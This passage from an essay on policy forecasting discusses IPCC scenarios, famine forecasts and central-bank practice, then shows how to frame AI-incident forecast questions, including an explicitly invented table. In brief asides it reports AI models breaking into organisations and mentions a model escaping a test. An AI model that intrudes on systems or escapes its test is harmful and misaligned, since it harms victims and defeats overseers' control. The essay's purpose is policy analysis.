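Climate scientists have argued about whether to put probabilities on such alternatives. In 2000, the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the UN's climate science body, published 40 emissions scenarios that assumed no new climate policies, and did not say which were likelier. The climatologist Stephen Schneider objected that without probabilities, policymakers can't judge how serious a danger is, and readers would make up their own. Two of the scenarios' creators, Arnulf Grübler and Nebojsa Nakicenovic, replied that emissions depend on human choices,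 which scientists can't treat like a natural process. Schneider's worry proved reasonable, because many researchers later described RCP8.5, a very high-emissions scenario from a later set, as "business as usual". In 2021 the IPCC called the likelihood of such high emissions low.

Epidemic modellers often forecast only a few weeks ahead, before new measures can have much effect, and use scenarios for longer periods. But the US COVID-19 hub's scenarios stayed realistic for only 22 weeks on average.

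Famine forecasters include the expected response in their forecasts. FEWS NET, an American early-warning network, counts planned food aid that is likely to arrive, so agencies can see who will still go hungry. It puts an exclamation mark on its maps where hunger would be at least one level worse without aid, because officials might otherwise conclude that the aid was unnecessary. These forecasts fail when their assumptions about aid are wrong. In March 2024, the international body that classifies food crises projected famine in northern Gaza by May. In June, its reviewers found that the available evidence did not show a famine, partly because more food had got in than the projection assumed. The body confirmed famine in part of Gaza in August 2025, after months in which far less food arrived.

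### One weak question, rewritten

The question "How many serious AI incidents will be recorded in 2028?" doesn't specify who judges seriousness or whose records count, and each forecaster has to guess what governments will do before then.

It also isn't clear what anyone would do with the answer. At the panel Harvard Kennedy School reported on, Ezra Karger of the Forecasting Research Institute said researchers should start with questions policymakers care about. Officials can help write these questions. Several members of the Bank of England's committee told Bernanke's team that working on the forecast with staff was useful preparation for the decision.

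Suppose an American official is deciding whether to support a law that requires independent security tests of AI agents. On 15 January 2027, forecasters could publish answers to these questions:

1. How many events from 2028 will the AI Incident Database list by 30 June 2029 in which an AI system directly caused a death or at least $1 million of damage? Two named reviewers will apply written rules. Official statements, lawsuits and product recalls make no difference to whether an event counts.
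2. In a confidential survey of 5,000 randomly chosen American organisations, what share will report that an AI system cost them at least $100,000 in 2028?
3. Which new federal rules will be in force throughout 2028: none, a law that fines companies for not reporting AI incidents, or that law plus compulsory security tests?
4. How many incidents and what share of organisations should we expect if each of those outcomes happens?
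5. What should we expect if the government imposed each option today, with everything else the same?

If the database changes its rules for including events, the reviewers will apply the old rules. If the database closes, the incident question will be void, but the survey question will remain valid.

These are invented answers:

| New federal rules | Chance | Incidents recorded if this happens | Organisations harmed if this happens | Incidents recorded if imposed today | Organisations harmed if imposed today |
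|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50% | 68 | 4.3% | 82 | 5.1% |
| Reporting law | 30% | 163 | 5.1% | 163 | 5.1% |
| Reporting law and security tests | 20% | 161 | 5.0% | 114 | 3.6% |
| All things considered | | 115 | 4.7% | | |

The current-policy forecast is 82 recorded incidents, with 5.1% of organisations harmed. To get the all-things-considered count, forecasters weight the count for each outcome by its chance:

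0.5 × 68 + 0.3 × 163 + 0.2 × 161 = 115

The forecasters therefore expect less harm than under current policy but more recorded incidents, because a reporting law would double the share of incidents that reach the database. The official would have missed this if they had published only a count.

She should base her decision on the figures for imposed rules, under which the full package would cut the share of organisations harmed from 5.1% to 3.6%. The figures conditional on Congress adopting each option make harm look worse with security tests (5.0%) than with no new rules (4.3%), for the same reason as in the licensing example.

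*Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* (Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock, 2022) recommends stating a policy's benefit as an absolute difference, such as 1.5 percentage points, and comparing policies by benefit per dollar. Halving a 1-in-1,000 threat does a hundred times as much good as halving a 1-in-100,000 threat, although an advocate could describe both as cutting risk by 50%.

All the figures in the table are averages, because weighting medians this way gives the wrong answer. Forecasters should also publish ranges. The count of 115 might have a range of 50 to 200, mostly because nobody knows whether a reporting law will pass.

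### Does each part earn its place?

A forecast that assumes current policy needs to give the date of that policy, because policy can change within days. CBO's February projections used trade policy as of 20 November 2025 and laws as of 14 January 2026. An AI forecaster who assumed "current policy" on 20 June 2026 would have assumed that the US government's order against Anthropic's models would stay in force, but the government lifted it ten days later. If the forecast gives a date, readers can at least tell that it is out of date.

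Forecasters should publish the chance of a policy response separately from its effect. CBO's *Answers to Questions for the Record* (2026) explains that the agency typically counts 50% of the budgetary effect of a proposed regulation, because the regulation may change or never take effect. If AI forecasters did the same with the full package, they would publish a harm figure of about 4.3%. An official couldn't tell from that figure whether the forecasters doubted that Congress would pass the law or that it would work. Forecasters can't cover every possible law, and readers can probably follow only two or three options, so forecasters should choose those that are likely or that an official is considering.

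Leaving official reactions out of the definition of an incident avoids the problem with the 2023 workshop's "moderate catastrophe", which required a senior official to express concern. It also stops governments from changing the count by commenting more or less often.

People can still argue over how a question resolves when it has a named source and written rules. Warren Hatch, who runs a forecasting company, points out in *The Hype and the Evidence about AI Forecasting* that prediction markets sometimes resolve on a technicality unrelated to what people thought they were betting on. That could happen here if the reporting law let companies report to the government confidentially. The public database might then record no more incidents than before, even if companies obeyed the law. The forecasters should say whether they expect the reports to be public.

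The survey is the most expensive part, but it has a good precedent. Criminologists ask random samples of people whether they have been victims of crime, because police figures rise when more victims report crimes, even if crime does not. With 5,000 responses, the survey would have a margin of error of about 0.6 percentage points, which is precise enough to tell 5.1% from 3.6%, but not from 4.7%. It would also miss harm to private individuals and break-ins that victims never noticed, as happened at some organisations that Claude models broke into. Officials should treat it as a check on the database, not a perfect measure of harm.

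Forecasters should also state the last date on which a decision could affect the result. If a testing regime takes six months to set up, Congress would have to pass the law by the middle of 2027 for the regime to operate throughout 2028. Central banks' decisions also take time to have an effect, and the Bank of England has often focused on its forecast of inflation two years ahead.

Karger and colleagues treat the choice of horizon as a trade-off between accuracy and time to act:

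usefulness = accuracy × rapidity of delivery

They use "rapidity" to mean how early a warning comes. A longer horizon leaves more time to act but makes forecasts less accurate, so usefulness peaks at an intermediate horizon. The peak is at 5 to 10 years under their pessimistic guess about how fast accuracy fades, and at 20 to 40 years under their optimistic one. They still give heavy weight to questions that resolve in one to three years, because officials can adjust as new forecasts arrive.

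Those long horizons look doubtful for AI. A model matched the best virologists at least five years before most experts in the biological-risk survey expected it. If accuracy fades that quickly, even 2028 is hard to forecast, and forecasters should update their estimates every few months.

### Publish, or brief officials in private?

Publishing a forecast lets outsiders check it and makes it harder for officials to ignore. But a public body may not feel free to say what it expects the government to do. People at the Bank of England told Bernanke's team that including unannounced tax and spending policies in a forecast could look like "front-running" ministers. The Federal Reserve's staff can use their best guess about fiscal policy because they do not publish their fiscal assumptions at the time of the forecast. A government AI institute would find it just as awkward to publish a forecast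 that its own minister would probably not act.

The institute could avoid this by publishing only the forecasts for imposed rules, which depend mainly on technical knowledge, and leaving independent forecasters to publish the chance that the government adopts each rule. The all-things-considered forecast would come from the independent forecasters, much as the Bank of England takes the path of interest rates in its forecasts from financial markets.

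Some forecasts are too dangerous to publish. Karger and colleagues say it would be reckless to hold a contest on which pathogens someone could most efficiently edit to cause havoc. They suggest slowing down where leading scientists see serious danger, as with engineered pandemics, but otherwise favour open research. A forecast about a specific weakness in hospital software would be kept private, but a forecast of the total number of hospital shutdowns could probably be published.

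Secrecy makes it harder to hold forecasters to account, since a ministry could publish only the forecasts that came true. It could prevent this by depositing every forecast with an auditor and publishing them all later. The Federal Reserve releases its staff forecasts after about five years. AI changes so fast that a delay of one or two years might be enough.

### Automatic triggers or discretion

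An automatic trigger is fast and predictable, and companies can't lobby it, but lawmakers can switch it off. American law requires automatic spending cuts when new legislation adds to the deficit on an official scorecard. In a question to the Congressional Budget Office (CBO), Representative Andrew Clyde complained that Congress frequently exempts bills or resets the scorecard to zero. CBO still assumes in its projections that the cuts will happen, because it isn't allowed to predict that Congress will prevent them. An AI forecaster who assumed that every capability threshold would work as written could likewise predict actions that lawmakers end up blocking.

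A policy trigger should also depend on something like an outside test, not on the forecast itself. If a forecast triggers a policy that changes the outcome, there may be no number the forecaster can publish that would turn out to be correct.

Woodford proposes a middle way in *The Case for Forecast Targeting as a Monetary Policy Strategy*. The central bank commits to a goal, such as 2% inflation in two years, then sets interest rates so that its forecast meets the goal. It publishes the forecast and explains its decision. An AI regulator could promise to keep below or at 10% its forecast chance of a billion-dollar AI cyberattack within two years. If it agreed with Ana that the chance was 40% under current rules and 10% with mandatory security standards, it would have to impose the standards or explain why it hadn't.

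A rule that ties action to a forecast is much easier to enforce for inflation, which statisticians measure every month. A regulator that didn't want to act on an AI risk could lower its forecast of an attack, and years might pass without one whether or not the forecast was right. Independent forecasts of the same risk would make it harder to hide such a change. For now, automatic triggers seem best suited to urgent, reversible steps, such as pausing a test after a model escapes. Lasting restrictions need someone who can weigh the drawbacks and take responsibility for the decision.

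### One headline number or several

In April 2026, the Bank of England's *Monetary Policy Report* (2026) set out three scenarios instead of the usual single main forecast, because conflict in the Middle East had made energy prices so uncertain. The rate-setting committee still voted 8–1 to keep rates at 3.75%. This is modest evidence that officials can agree on a decision without a main forecast, since leaving rates unchanged may be the easiest decision to agree on.

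In Central Banking's *BoE's scenarios are best way forward, say ex-MPC members*, former members of the Monetary Policy Committee defended the Bank of England's new use of scenarios as suited to very uncertain times. Taylor supports scenarios but thinks they can't replace a main forecast. He argues that forecasters need a starting point to build scenarios from, and that other people will supply a main view if the Bank doesn't state its own. He also cites former member Charles Goodhart's warning that readers tend to treat the middle of three scenarios as the most likely.

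Taylor's figures show how that could mislead. The Bank's usual method would have produced a forecast between its mildest and middle scenarios, so a reader who took the middle scenario as the Bank's expectation would have expected too much inflation. Bank staff based the third, much more extreme scenario on energy prices that, according to markets, had only about a 5% chance of being exceeded. Taylor suggests giving the public some guidance about probabilities, which is close to what Schneider wanted from the IPCC.

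For AI, the best compromise is probably a headline with two numbers, such as "5.1% of organisations harmed if nothing changes, 4.7% allowing for the new rules we expect", with the full table underneath. A journalist may quote only one of the numbers, but it would come with its assumption.

### Does an expected response make officials complacent?

If officials read that a danger is low because the government will probably act, they may decide they don't need to act. Ben's 16% forecast could defeat itself in this way, because it relied on governments acting.

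Woodford describes a related danger in central banking, where a bank could keep policy loose today and forecast that inflation will fall because policy will be tighter in two years. If it said the same thing every year, eventually nobody would believe its forecasts. A government could do the same with AI risk by repeatedly forecasting low risk on the basis of a law it plans to pass later.

Leaving out the policy response also causes problems. Bernanke notes that a scenario without one overstates the damage, and that forecasts based on unrealistic assumptions can reduce public confidence in the Bank. If several alarming AI forecasts turn out wrong because governments acted, as everyone expected, officials may begin to ignore such forecasts.

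Some scholars think forecasters should deliberately overestimate existential risks, because underestimating them is worse. Karger and colleagues reject this. They argue that if officials pay attention only to risks above 1%, researchers should explain why smaller risks matter instead of changing the forecast. Officials can give extra weight to the worst outcomes when they decide what to do.

The complacency argument is plausible, but nobody seems to have tested it on AI policy. Karger and colleagues propose randomised trials in which policymakers see different sets of forecasts, to find out which ones change their minds. A similar trial could show some officials only the 16% and others the 40% and the 10% as well, then ask both groups how urgently they would act. Until someone runs it, forecasters can reduce the risk of complacency by printing the current-policy figure as prominently as the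 lower one and stating who has to act, and by when, for the lower one to come true.
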